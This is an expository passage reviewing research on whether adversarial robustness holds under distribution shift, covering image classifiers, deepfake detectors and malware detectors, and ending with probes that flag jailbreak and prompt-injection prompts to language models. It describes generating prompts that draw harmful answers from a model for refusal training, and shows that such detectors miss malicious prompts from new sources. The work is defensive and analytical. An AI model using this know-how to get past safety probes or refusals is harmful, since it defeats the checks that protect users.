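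Improvements under simulated shifts may not carry over to real ones either. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested a large collection of ImageNet classifiers on both kinds. They found that methods for resisting synthetic changes, including adversarial perturbations, gave little or no extra accuracy on natural shifts after accounting for each classifier's ordinary accuracy. Their study measured accuracy without an attacker, so it doesn't directly show what happens to robust accuracy, but it is a good reason not to substitute simulated fog for photographs of real fog. Simulated corruptions are more useful as an easy way to find collapses in accuracy, while real images from the place of use give better evidence of how well the classifier will do there.

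### Training on several domains

Every classifier in the main comparisons of OODRobustBench was trained on a single dataset. In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on several domains (image collections with the same classes but different styles or origins) and tested them on a domain that none of them had seen. They conclude that robustness does generalise to unseen domains, which seems to contradict the 2024 result.

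The experiments used four image collections. PACS mixes photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and OfficeHome has everyday objects in several styles. VLCS combines older photograph datasets, and TerraIncognita has pictures of wild animals from automatic cameras at different locations. All the networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet. Training then gave equal weight to clean images and images altered by five-step PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual CIFAR-10 budget. The researchers chose checkpoints using validation images from the training domains only, so the unseen domain did not influence any decision.

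The table gives their results under AutoAttack, in per cent. The "surviving" columns show robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy, as in the calculation for the top CIFAR-10 classifier.

| Collection | Clean, training domains | Robust, training domains | Surviving | Clean, unseen domain | Robust, unseen domain | Surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 92.8 | 76.0 | 82 | 75.3 | 56.7 | 75 |
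| OfficeHome | 72.0 | 52.3 | 73 | 52.2 | 34.0 | 65 |
| VLCS | 79.7 | 58.8 | 74 | 69.2 | 47.1 | 68 |
| TerraIncognita | 71.6 | 52.9 | 74 | 27.5 | 4.0 | 14 |

The results on PACS, OfficeHome and VLCS are evidence that robustness carries over to unseen domains. Of the images that the classifier recognised in the unseen domain, it still recognised most under attack, and this share was only 6 to 8 percentage points lower than in the training domains. Most of the loss in robust accuracy came from images that the classifier got wrong even without an attack. Networks without adversarial training had robust accuracies below 1% in every unseen domain, so adversarial training on other domains helped greatly.

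On TerraIncognita, the classifier recognised only about a quarter of the animals at the new location, and the attack succeeded on most of those. The OfficeHome and TerraIncognita classifiers had almost the same robust accuracy in their training domains, 52.3% and 52.9%, but differed by 30 points in the unseen ones. A buyer can't predict this difference from an in-distribution score, because it comes from how far the new domain is from the old ones.

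Alhamoud and colleagues measured visual similarity between domains with the FID, which compares the average features that a neural network extracts from two sets of images and how those features vary. The FID did not correlate well with how much robustness carried over, so a buyer can't assume that a classifier will stay robust just because the new photographs look much like the old ones.

The in-distribution score did help to choose between training methods. TRADES gave higher robust accuracy than PGD training in the training domains of all four collections and in all four unseen domains. Some of these differences are too small to mean much. AutoAttack is a stronger attack than PGD, so robust accuracy should be lower under it, but in several unseen domains it was slightly higher. This suggests that a difference of a point could be noise.

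Compared with ordinary training, PGD training also lowered clean accuracy in the unseen domain by 5 to 7 points on PACS, OfficeHome and VLCS, and by 17 points on TerraIncognita. Earlier research had found that adversarially trained networks adapt well to new tasks after further training on images from those tasks. Alhamoud and colleagues found no such benefit for classifiers that have to work on new images without further training.

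They tested certified robustness using randomised smoothing, where the classifier looks at many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. The guarantees also carried over to unseen domains, both for changes to pixel values and for deformations such as rotation and scaling. In a medical application with a real shift in the data, adversarial training greatly improved robustness on the new data with little effect on clean accuracy.

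### Whether the two studies conflict

The two studies use different baselines, so they can both be right. Alhamoud and colleagues mainly ask whether an adversarially trained classifier keeps any useful robustness in a new domain, compared with an undefended network, which has almost none. Li and colleagues ask how far the classifier falls below its own in-distribution score. The four losses in the table are 19, 18, 12 and 49 points. They average about 25 points, which is within the range of 18 to 27 that Li and colleagues found.

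We can't tell from this comparison whether training on several domains helped, because the studies used different images, budgets and starting weights. The shift from paintings to photographs may also be harder than the one from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1. A fair test would train one classifier on 9,000 images from a single domain and another on 3,000 from each of three domains, then attack both on a fourth.

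Both studies support using in-distribution scores to choose between training methods, but not quoting them as the robustness a buyer will get.

### When the new data are harder to defend

A classifier may score low on new images because they are harder for any classifier to classify robustly, even one trained on them, rather than because its robustness failed to transfer. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) showed that this can happen in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*. They made altered versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10 that kept the meaning of every image, then trained new networks on each version and tested them on that same version. Clean accuracy after ordinary training was similar across the versions, but robust accuracy after adversarial training differed significantly.

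To separate the two explanations, a tester can adversarially train a second classifier on images from the new source. Write $\mathrm{RA}_P(f_P)$ for the first classifier's robust accuracy on the old source $P$, and $f_Q$ for the classifier trained on the new source $Q$. The loss then splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{RA}_P(f_P) - \mathrm{RA}_Q(f_P) = \underbrace{\left(\mathrm{RA}_P(f_P) - \mathrm{RA}_Q(f_Q)\right)}_{\text{harder data}} + \underbrace{\left(\mathrm{RA}_Q(f_Q) - \mathrm{RA}_Q(f_P)\right)}_{\text{failure to carry over}}$$

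Suppose the seller's classifier scores 60% on the old images and 40% on the buyer's, and a classifier trained on the buyer's images scores 45% on held-out images from the same source. Retraining on the buyer's images would then recover only about 5 of the 20 points lost. The other 15 are lost because the buyer's images are harder to classify, so the buyer would do better to improve the cameras or limit what an attacker can do. If the second classifier scored 58% instead, retraining would recover about 18 points and be well worthwhile.

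The two training sets should be the same size, because a classifier trained on fewer images usually does worse. This makes the comparison difficult for a buyer with few labelled photographs, but even a rough result could prevent an unnecessary round of retraining.

### Poor coverage in language models

Hu and colleagues argue that gaps in the training data also explain why adversarially trained language models fail on simple rewordings. Their models generate text instead of choosing a label, and they fail by producing a harmful answer, so the results don't transfer directly to classifiers. The remedy is still relevant because it is meant to fill those gaps before testing on new data.

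The method, distributional adversarial training, starts with harmful answers. For each one, a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, writes 1,000 prompts that could plausibly have come before it. Hu and colleagues keep the 16 prompts per answer that best elicit harmful text from the model they want to protect, 1,600 in total. They then train that model to refuse these prompts even when the numbers that represent the words are changed slightly in the way that makes refusal least likely.

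They support their diagnosis by showing that prompts written this way against one model also worked on five others, far more often than prompts from two standard attacks did. A quirk of one network would be unlikely to affect the others, so this suggests that the safety training of all the models did not cover the same region of ordinary language.

They also prove a limit on the remaining error. If the worst-case loss never exceeds $M$ in size, and the generated prompts differ from real ones by at most $\varepsilon$ on average in total variation (the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any set of prompts), then

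$$|R_{\mathrm{pop}} - R_{\mathrm{diff}}| \le 2M\varepsilon$$

where $R_{\mathrm{diff}}$ is the robust risk on generated prompts. With $M = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the two risks can differ by at most 0.1. In practice nobody knows $\varepsilon$, because that would require knowing the true distribution of prompts. Keeping only the most effective 16 in every 1,000 also changes the distribution, so the theorem doesn't directly cover the prompts used in training.

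Hu and colleagues report substantially higher robustness than earlier methods. They tested on harmful requests from a different dataset than the one used in training, which makes the result more convincing than a random split would. However, one of the test attacks generates prompts with the same diffusion technique used in training, so resisting it is weaker evidence of robustness to prompts from other sources.

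## Changing the attack and the data together

The buyer's images and the attackers' methods will probably both differ from what the seller tested. Tests that change only one of them have found average losses of about 20 points or more, but they don't show whether the two losses add together. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, 2026) changed both and found that adversarial training stopped almost all attacks on familiar images but often made attacks on unfamiliar images more successful. Both findings are less certain than they look from the numbers.

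### Five deepfake detectors and two datasets

A deepfake detector classifies a picture of a face as genuine or fake. Serrano and colleagues trained five detectors (Xception, UCF, RECCE, SPSL and SRM) on FaceForensics++, a collection of genuine videos and fakes made with four forgery methods. They split the collection by video so that near-identical frames couldn't appear in both the training and test sets. They also tested the detectors on Celeb-DF-V2, whose fakes come from a face-swapping method that FaceForensics++ doesn't include.

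They used FGSM, a four-step PGD and FPBA, all with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 9/255. FPBA was designed to fool deepfake detectors. It also alters the image's frequencies (its mix of coarse and fine detail), which some detectors check for traces of forgery.

All eleven training strategies mixed 80% clean images with 20% adversarial ones. Seven of them, one for each possible combination of the three attacks, used adversarial images crafted on a detector of the same architecture as the one in training. The other four used images crafted on all five detectors, with one strategy for each single attack and one for all three together.

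Each test falls into one of four cases, depending on which dataset the image came from and whether the attacker crafted it on a detector with the same architecture as the target. The table gives the attack success rate (%), averaged over the three attacks and five detectors.

| Adversarial training | FaceForensics++, same architecture | FaceForensics++, different architecture | Celeb-DF-V2, same architecture | Celeb-DF-V2, different architecture |
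|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7 | 68.7 | 53.0 | 55.8 |
| FGSM | 31.5 | 37.1 | 66.1 | 66.0 |
| PGD | 20.2 | 34.2 | 58.4 | 59.9 |
| FPBA | 28.6 | 44.3 | 47.5 | 51.7 |
| All three attacks | 1.1 | 20.1 | 59.1 | 60.8 |
| All three, crafted on all five detectors | 5.2 | 6.2 | 57.3 | 57.0 |

Training on all three attacks cut the attack success rate on FaceForensics++ from 85.7% to 1.1% when the architectures matched. On Celeb-DF-V2, the same training raised the rate from 53.0% to 59.1%, and FGSM training raised it to 66.1%. Only training on FPBA clearly lowered it, to 47.5%. A developer who chose a strategy by its FaceForensics++ score would have picked one that did worse on Celeb-DF-V2 than no adversarial training.

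### Attacks left out of training

Serrano and colleagues also trained detectors on two of the attacks and tested them on the third. The table compares these detectors with undefended ones of the same architecture under the same attack.

| Left-out attack | FaceForensics++, undefended | FaceForensics++, trained on the other two | Celeb-DF-V2, undefended | Celeb-DF-V2, trained on the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
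| FPBA | 85.8 | 35.7 | 45.5 | 64.1 |
| FGSM | 71.7 | 29.7 | 48.4 | 55.5 |
| PGD | 99.6 | 29.7 | 65.1 | 68.1 |

Training on two attacks gave substantial protection against the third on familiar images, but on Celeb-DF-V2 every left-out attack succeeded more often against the adversarially trained detectors than against undefended ones.

Changing the attack and the images together raised the attack success rate by less than the sum of the two separate increases. On average, a left-out attack succeeded on 31.7% of FaceForensics++ images, about 31 points more than when training included all three attacks. Changing only the images added 58 points. Together these increases would give a success rate of about 90%, but the left-out attacks averaged 62.6% on Celeb-DF-V2, only 3.5 points above the rate for known attacks. The difference was small because changing the images had already removed most of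 the protection.

### Adversarial images saved from the old detectors

Serrano and colleagues call the case behind the 1.1% in the first table "white box", but they crafted every test image on the original detectors, before adversarial training. A real white-box attacker would craft new images on the retrained detector. They didn't test how often that would succeed, but the rate is probably much higher than 1.1%.

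The individual detectors seem to have learned to recognise particular perturbations. After FGSM training, FGSM succeeded on at most 1.4% of images for any detector, while PGD succeeded on 7.9% to 72.0% and FPBA on 24.9% to 68.5%, depending on the detector. Serrano and colleagues report no catastrophic overfitting, but they judged this by performance on clean images, which can't show a weakness to other attacks.

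After PGD training, PGD attacks succeeded on at most 0.3% of images, but FGSM attacks, which are normally weaker, succeeded on up to 42.7%. A detector that really resisted PGD should usually resist FGSM too.

The results for architecture show the same pattern. Against undefended detectors, attacks succeeded less often when the attacker used a different architecture from the detector's (68.7% compared with 85.7%), as expected. After the detectors were trained on all three attacks, attacks from a different architecture succeeded far more often than those from the same one (20.1% compared with 1.1%). The detectors had trained on perturbations from one architecture and were less robust to those from another. Crafting training images on all five detectors removed nearly all of this difference, but the attacks' success rate on Celeb-DF-V2 was still 57%.

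### Ordinary errors on Celeb-DF-V2

Serrano and colleagues count an attack as successful whenever the detector gets the attacked image wrong, even if it also got the clean one wrong. This matters little on FaceForensics++, where the undefended detectors did well on clean images, but more on Celeb-DF-V2. Their average clean AUC (the probability that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine image) fell from 95.4% on FaceForensics++ to 79.8% on Celeb-DF-V2.

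AUC doesn't give the error rate directly. If the scores for genuine and fake images followed normal distributions with equal spread, then at an AUC of 79.8% even the best threshold would misclassify about 28% of a balanced set of clean images. A large part of the 53.0% attack success could therefore be ordinary error. Random guessing on a two-class task would also be wrong about 50% of the time.

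Ordinary error is a less convincing explanation for the rise after adversarial training. Clean AUC on Celeb-DF-V2 improved to between 81.7% and 82.9% under every strategy for which Serrano and colleagues report it. The detectors separated clean fakes from genuine images slightly better but misclassified more attacked images. Training may still have moved the scores relative to the threshold, which would change the number of errors without changing AUC.

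The undefended baseline has a further problem. When the architectures matched, the attacker crafted the Celeb-DF-V2 images on the same undefended detector used in the test, so this was a white-box attack. PGD should have succeeded almost every time, as it did on FaceForensics++ (99.6%), but it succeeded on only 65.1% of images. A new dataset doesn't normally protect an undefended network. Alhamoud and colleagues found that such networks had robust accuracy below 1% in every unseen domain, even though the attack budget was less than a quarter as large.

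Serrano and colleagues don't explain the gap. If some technical fault weakened the attacks on Celeb-DF-V2, the 53.0% baseline is too low, and the claim that adversarial training made the detectors worse may be wrong. The finding that robustness didn't carry over to Celeb-DF-V2 is better supported, because the adversarially trained detectors in the first table still misclassified between 47.5% and 66.1% of those attacked images.

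### Averages that don't match

One comparison in the text also understates the effect of PGD training. The reported drop in attack success, from 99.6% to 20.2%, compares the figure for PGD alone with the average over all three attacks. Attack success fell from 85.7% to 20.2% on average across the three attacks, and from 99.6% to about 0.1% for PGD.

The attack mitigation rate, meant to be the share of the original attack success that training removed, causes more trouble:

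$$\mathrm{AMR} = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}}}$$

On Celeb-DF-V2 with matching architectures, PGD training raised average attack success from 53.0% to 58.4%, a mitigation rate of −10%, but Serrano and colleagues report +10.3%. FPBA training lowered attack success to 47.5%, a rate of +10%, but they report −4.4%.

They may have calculated a mitigation rate for each detector and attack, then averaged those rates. Suppose training cuts one attack's success from 20% to 10% and raises another's from 80% to 100%. The mitigation rates are +50% and −25%, which average +12.5%, even though average attack success rose from 50% to 55%. The attack success rates are a safer guide to whether a strategy helped.

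### The DUMB and DUMBer experiments

The four cases come from *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023). DUMB stands for dataset sources, model architecture and balance (the proportion of each class in the training data). An attacker who can't see the victim's network can train a substitute, craft adversarial images on it and hope that they also fool the victim. The substitute can match or differ from the victim on each of the three, which gives eight cases.

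Alecci and colleagues call datasets different when the substitute and the victim were trained on different sources. In the Thales experiment, every detector was trained on FaceForensics++ and only the attacked images came from elsewhere. Those results therefore provide little evidence about an attacker who has no access to the victim's training data.

In *DUMB and DUMBer*, Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues (2025) added adversarial training to the original design. They used three easy two-class tasks (bicycles and motorbikes, cats and dogs, men and women), with photographs from Bing and Google. For each task they trained 240 classifiers, covering two sources, three architectures, four class balances and ten training strategies, including ordinary training. They ran about 130,000 tests with 13 attacks. Unlike Serrano and colleagues, they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier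 had labelled the clean image correctly.

Adversarial training made the attack more successful in 20.5% of assessments, but in 72.5% of these cases the attack had originally succeeded less than a fifth of the time. A rise from 2% to 3% counts as a mitigation rate of −50%, though it affects only one image in a hundred. Training rarely made strong attacks more successful. An "adaptive" strategy, which crafts new examples during training as the network changes, often cut their success rate by more than 60%.

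Marchiori and colleagues report that 32.0% of the failures came from one case, where the attacker had the same data source but a different architecture and class balance. They call this a high failure rate, but it is a share of all failures, and that case makes up a quarter of the tests. Substitutes with a different architecture account for two thirds of the tests and 81% of the failures. From the study design, we can estimate that adversarial training backfired in about 25% of these tests, compared with about 11.5% when the architectures matched.

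By the same calculation, the data source made almost no difference, with failure rates of about 21% when the sources matched and 20% when they differed. This is consistent with the deepfake results, because Bing and Google photographs of cats are probably much more alike than fakes made by different forgery methods. However, on the hardest task, telling men from women, adversarial training gave much less protection when the sources differed.

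Marchiori and colleagues also crafted their gradient attacks on networks without adversarial training. Their results therefore apply to attackers who rely on an undefended substitute model. This is a realistic threat for some buyers, but it is easier to resist than an attacker who knows the defence.

### How adversarial training can increase reliance on spurious features

Adversarial training might also make a classifier worse on new data by changing which features it relies on. Core features, such as the shape of a bird's beak, determine the label, while spurious features, such as water behind a waterbird, are only correlated with it in the training data. Random folds all contain the same spurious features, so using them doesn't lower a classifier's k-fold score.

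Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, began with linear regression, where the model predicts a number $y$ from a weighted sum of features. For weights $\theta$ and an attacker with an $\ell_p$ budget of $\varepsilon$, the worst squared error on one input is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon}\left(y - \langle x+\delta, \theta\rangle\right)^2 = \left(|y - \langle x,\theta\rangle| + \varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\right)^2, \qquad \frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{q}=1$$

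The attacker adds $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q$ to the ordinary error, so adversarial training favours weights with a small $\|\theta\|_q$, even if they predict slightly worse on clean inputs.

Suppose $y$ equals a core feature $x_1$, and a spurious feature $x_2$ has almost the same value as $x_1$ in the training data. A model can use only the core feature, with weights $(1, 0)$, or both features, with weights $(0.5, 0.5)$. Both models predict almost equally well on clean training data. An $\ell_2$ attacker can change the output of the core-only model by $\varepsilon$, but that of the two-feature model by only $0.71\varepsilon$. For an $\ell_1$ attacker, the figures are $\varepsilon$ and $0.5\varepsilon$. Adversarial training against either attack therefore favours the two-feature model. If $x_2$ stops following $x_1$ in deployment, half of that model's weight is on a feature unrelated to $y$.

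An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can change both models' outputs by $\varepsilon$, because changing one feature doesn't limit how much the attacker can change the other. Training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks therefore favors the spurious feature only if it has a larger scale. If $x_2$ is about twice $x_1$, the weights $(0, 0.5)$ predict almost as well as $(1, 0)$ and halve the effect of the attack.

Moayeri and colleagues found the same differences between norms in their simulations. When they broke the correlation, models that used all the features lost more than models restricted to core features. The theory assumes normally distributed data, unlimited training examples, and core and spurious features that occupy separate parts of the input. The last assumption roughly holds for backgrounds but not for features such as an image's overall colour.

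### Backgrounds in real images

Moayeri and colleagues then compared 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks with ordinarily trained ones. Because adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean ImageNet images, they measured each network's accuracy on new data as a proportion of its clean accuracy. This proportion was about the same for both groups on images with corruptions such as noise and blur, which damage object and background alike. It was lower for the adversarially trained networks on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual settings and positions.

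ObjectNet changes the viewpoint as well as the background, so it can't separate their effects. ImageNet-9 is a better test because it pastes objects onto new backgrounds, taken either from another picture of the same class or from a random class. The drop in accuracy between the two measures reliance on backgrounds. This drop was 9.7% of the original accuracy for an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, and 18.9% after $\ell_2$ adversarial training with a budget of 5.

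The absolute drop was larger than for ordinary training in nine of the ten $\ell_2$-trained networks, but only five of the ten $\ell_\infty$-trained ones. On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, the counts were ten and six. This is good evidence that $\ell_2$ training increases reliance on backgrounds, but the $\ell_\infty$ results are close to even. Some $\ell_\infty$-trained networks in a further set seemed to rely on backgrounds less than ordinary ones, which the theory doesn't explain.

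This complicates the choice of norm, because robustness from $\ell_2$ training carried over better to several unseen attacks in tests by Kang et al. and Laidlaw et al., but such training may reduce accuracy more when backgrounds change. The background experiments measured accuracy on clean images, so how much background changes reduce robust accuracy is still unknown.

Spurious features can also inflate a robustness score. Moayeri and colleagues gave CIFAR-10 images a colour tint that usually matched one half of the classes, then trained networks in the ordinary way. On test images that kept the tint, accuracy under attack rose as the tint became more reliable, by up to four times as much as clean accuracy did. A k-fold test on such data would give the classifier a higher score for using the tint, and the apparent robustness could vanish on images without it.

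### Cases where adversarial training helps under shift

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, worked out when the trade-off should reverse. Their model has one core feature and one spurious feature, each normally distributed around opposite means for its two values. Whether the trade-off should reverse depends on how often the spurious feature matches the label in training and on what they call separability, the distance between the means relative to the spread.

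To simplify the mathematics, they replace adversarial training with two stages. They fit a linear classifier to clean data, use it to craft one set of perturbations, and fit a second classifier to the perturbed data. They compare the two classifiers on clean test data where the spurious feature no longer predicts the label.

They found that $\ell_\infty$ perturbations can improve accuracy on the new data when the spurious correlation is moderate. When the correlation is very strong, accuracy still improves if the core feature is more separable than the spurious one. If the spurious feature is more separable, both $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ perturbations can make the classifier worse.

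A small example illustrates the role of separability. Suppose the core feature has means of 2 and −2, and the spurious feature has means of 1 and −1, with equal spread. An $\ell_\infty$ attack with a budget of 0.5 moves every mean 0.5 closer to zero, which reduces their sizes to 1.5 and 0.5. The core feature goes from twice as strong as the spurious one to three times as strong. If the spurious feature were stronger, the attack would increase its advantage instead. An $\ell_2$ attack changes each feature in proportion to its weight in the first classifier. That classifier already discounts the spurious feature, so the attack weakens the core feature proportionally more.

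Wang and colleagues got similar results when they crafted new perturbations at every training step. But all their experiments used linear classifiers and synthetic data, and their calculations used a tiny budget of 0.01 for features with means between 0.5 and 3. They acknowledge that separability is hard to measure in real data, so a developer can't yet use the theory to predict what will happen to an image classifier.

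In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) trained networks on recordings aimed at individual birds and tested them on recordings from unattended microphones, which often contain several species and background noise. Adversarial training improved clean performance on the test recordings by up to 10.5% relative to ordinary training.

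Adversarial training also helped when the attack changed. Heinrich and colleagues trained one network against perturbations that increase its classification loss, then tested it against perturbations that disrupt its internal signals. At a budget of 0.01, a score for how much performance the network keeps under attack was 0.89, compared with 0.74 after ordinary training. This was a white-box attack, unlike those on the retrained deepfake detectors. The two attacks were fairly similar, though, since both used gradients.

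Serrano and colleagues suggest that the deepfake detectors overfitted to the perturbations used in training. This fits the detectors' uneven results on FaceForensics++, where they resisted the exact attacks they had trained on but often failed against others. Spurious features don't explain the results as well. If adversarial training had made the detectors rely more on cues specific to FaceForensics++, they should have become worse at separating clean fakes from genuine images in Celeb-DF-V2, but their AUC rose.

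## Building folds that resemble deployment

Most developers don't have a second dataset like Celeb-DF-V2 to test on, but they can learn something similar from their own data by choosing the folds differently. A random fold holds out single images, so it imitates a deployment where only the images are new. Usually something larger is new as well, such as a person, site, camera, date or attack. Developers should decide which of these will be new in deployment, then hold out whole units of that kind.

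### Grouped folds

Suppose the seller's 10,000 photographs show 500 people, with 20 photographs of each. With five random folds, each held-out photograph has about 15 others of the same person in the training data. The classifier can score well partly by remembering faces and clothes, which won't help with strangers. Grouped folds keep all of a person's photographs together, so each classifier trains on 400 people and is tested on the other 100. Serrano and colleagues did this with videos. Keeping altered copies in the same fold as their original follows the same principle.

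Grouping folds by person is the wrong choice when the deployed model will see the same people it was trained on. A face-recognition lock only has to recognise its registered users, so its developer should hold out new photographs of those users. Grouping by person also doesn't measure performance on new cameras if one camera took all the photographs.

The group can also be a subtype of one class. In *Generalizing Fault Detection Against Domain Shifts Using Stratification-Aware Cross-Validation*, Tan, Jin and colleagues (2020) studied detectors of faults in power grids and building equipment, where the class "faulty" covers many types of fault. Random folds put every type in both training and test data. The researchers instead held out one type at a time and used the scores to choose the detectors' settings. In three case studies, they report substantially better detection of fault types that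 were missing from the training data. Stratified k-fold, despite its similar name, keeps the proportions of the classes or subgroups the same in every fold.

### Leave-one-source-out folds

In leave-one-source-out testing, each fold is all the data from one hospital, camera or dataset. This suits a buyer whose images will come from a source the seller has never used. It is too pessimistic for a hospital group whose four scanners all supply training data and will all stay in use, so that group's folds should hold out patients instead.

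The sources have to differ from each other about as much as the buyer's source differs from them. Testing on photographs from Bing after training on similar ones from Google is barely harder than testing on a random split. Uneven source sizes can also distort the scores. If one camera took 6,000 of the 10,000 photographs, the classifier tested on that camera trains on the other 4,000, and its low score may come from having less training data. Capping the number of images per source reduces this problem.

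### Time-ordered splits

A time-ordered split puts data up to a certain date in the training set and later data in the test set. This matters most when inputs change quickly, as malware does. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) retested two published malware detectors using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. The table gives the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged apps that are malicious) and recall (the share of malicious apps that are flagged).

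| Test | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Testing on apps older than the training apps | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malicious and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Malware comes in families of closely related programs. Random folds usually put at least one member of each family in the training data, but a deployed detector has to classify families that didn't exist when it was trained. The apps and detectors are now old, so these figures don't describe current products, but they still show how much a score can depend on the split.

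Pendlebury and colleagues set three conditions for a realistic test:

- Every training app must be older than every test app.
- The malicious and harmless apps in each test period must come from the same dates. Otherwise a detector can separate them by the version of Android they were written for.
- The test set must contain a realistic share of malware. They used 10%, and estimates for Android ranged from 6% to 18.8%.

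The third condition is easy to underestimate. On a test set that is 90% malware, a detector that called every app malicious would score 0.95. When both training and test data had that proportion of malware, MaMaDroid scored 0.97 in cross-validation and 0.96 in the time-ordered test, so it appeared not to decay.

To summarise decay in one number, they average the score over time. The first and last test periods count half as much as the others. If $f_k$ is the score in the $k$-th of $N$ periods, the area under time is

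$$\mathrm{AUT} = \frac{1}{N-1}\left(\frac{f_1}{2} + f_2 + \dots + f_{N-1} + \frac{f_N}{2}\right)$$

Monthly F1 scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 give an area under time of 0.6, and the same formula works with robust accuracy. Over 24 months, a deep network scored 0.64 and DREBIN scored 0.58, but DREBIN did better in the first few months, so the better choice depends on how soon the developer will retrain. However, the extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024) reports that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

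If inputs don't drift, a time-ordered split needlessly withholds recent data that could improve training. Pendlebury and colleagues accept ordinary k-fold testing in that case, provided the second and third conditions hold. Splitting by date can also be misleading. If a developer took photographs with one camera in 2023 and another in 2025, splitting them by date amounts to splitting them by camera.

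A developer can also split attacks by date, training against those published before a certain year and testing with later ones. Some of the later attacks were designed to beat earlier defences, as a real attacker's would be.

### Random folds and whole datasets compared

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, compared random folds with leave-one-dataset-out folds for classifiers that detect malicious prompts. These prompts may ask a language model for harmful content, try to get it to ignore its safety training (a jailbreak), or hide instructions in text the model will read, such as an email (a prompt injection). Fomin combined 18 datasets totaling about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. For each prompt, he recorded a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. He trained linear probes, simple classifiers that use a weighted sum of these numbers, to separate malicious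 from harmless prompts.

For the leave-one-dataset-out test, he merged two similar datasets, which left 17 folds. The table gives the AUC for telling malicious prompts from harmless ones.

| Language model | Five random folds | Leave-one-dataset-out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
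| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

For Llama, the chance that the probe scores a random harmless prompt as more suspicious than a random malicious one rose from 1 in 250 to about 1 in 11. A lack of training data doesn't explain the increase. The largest dataset had 15,000 prompts, so each leave-one-dataset-out probe trained on at least 85% of the data, compared with 80% for the random folds.

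Fomin also compared accuracy on six datasets that have official test sets. He tested each one twice, first with other prompts from that dataset in training, then with the whole dataset left out. The accuracy gap ranged from 1.2 points on SafeGuard to 25.4 on Jayavibhav. These gaps are approximate because the two tests used different samples of prompts. One dataset had only 116 test prompts, so its gap of 2.5 points could easily be chance.

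### How a probe can score well by recognising the dataset

Five of the datasets contain only harmless prompts and six contain only malicious ones, so any sign that a prompt comes from the Enron email archive, for example, also shows that it is harmless.

We can use the size and class balance of each dataset to estimate how accurate this shortcut would be. A classifier that always identified the dataset and gave its more common label would be right on about 90% of the prompts without detecting malice, and it would be useless on a new dataset. The probes had enough information to do something similar. A linear classifier trained to name the dataset was right 89.1% of the time from the raw activations and 96.6% from a sparse version meant to give each concept its own number, compared with 5.6% for random guessing.

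Single-class datasets don't fully explain the gap, which was still 12.5 points on five datasets containing both classes. Fomin also looked at the 50 features with the largest weights in the sparse version and found that 14 lost more than half their weight when he left out a particular dataset. But removing the features he had identified as shortcuts changed the average AUC by only 0.1 points, so he doesn't claim that they cause the gap.

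Part of the gap may come from how he calculated the overall AUC. It combines scores from 17 separately trained probes, and the best threshold for calling a prompt malicious ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. Scores on such different scales can lower the combined AUC even if each probe ranks prompts within its own dataset well. The varying thresholds would still be a problem for a buyer who has to set one in advance.

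None of seven standard remedies closed the gap. The abstract lists "adversarial training" among them, meaning domain-adversarial training rather than the training used to resist adversarial examples. The domain-adversarial method adds a second classifier to predict which dataset an input came from, and trains the main network to make those predictions fail. It doesn't alter any inputs. It improved accuracy by 0.4 points, and the results varied a lot between runs.

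These results come from a workshop paper by one researcher at Zenity, a company that sells security products for AI agents. He didn't train the probes on adversarial examples or test them against an attacker who adapts to them, and he says that leave-one-dataset-out testing doesn't measure adversarial robustness. The study is good evidence that random folds can overstate performance on new sources, but it doesn't show how much robust accuracy an adversarially trained image classifier would lose.

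### When two sources are too alike

Fomin's results also show why similar sources should share a fold. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of direct requests for harmful content. The probe detected 71.1% of such requests on average when he left out one dataset at a time, but only 44.6% when he left out both. Holding out whole categories lowered accuracy on jailbreaks and prompt injections by only about a point.

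Exact copies are a simpler problem. About 10.5% of the prompts, all of them harmless, also appeared in another dataset. A developer should search for duplicates across sources before making the folds, because a copy in the training data makes a held-out source easier to classify than a new one would be.

### Probes that learned the wrong cues

Wang, Wei and colleagues (*False Sense of Security*, 2025; Findings of ACL 2026) found much larger failures in similar probes. They trained each probe on one dataset of harmless prompts and one of malicious prompts, so a prompt's dataset always revealed its class. On held-out prompts from the same datasets, every probe was more than 98% accurate. On two new malicious datasets, the probes detected between 0% and 43% of the prompts. The probes correctly labelled 79% to 95% of a new harmless dataset, so they mostly failed by missing malicious prompts.

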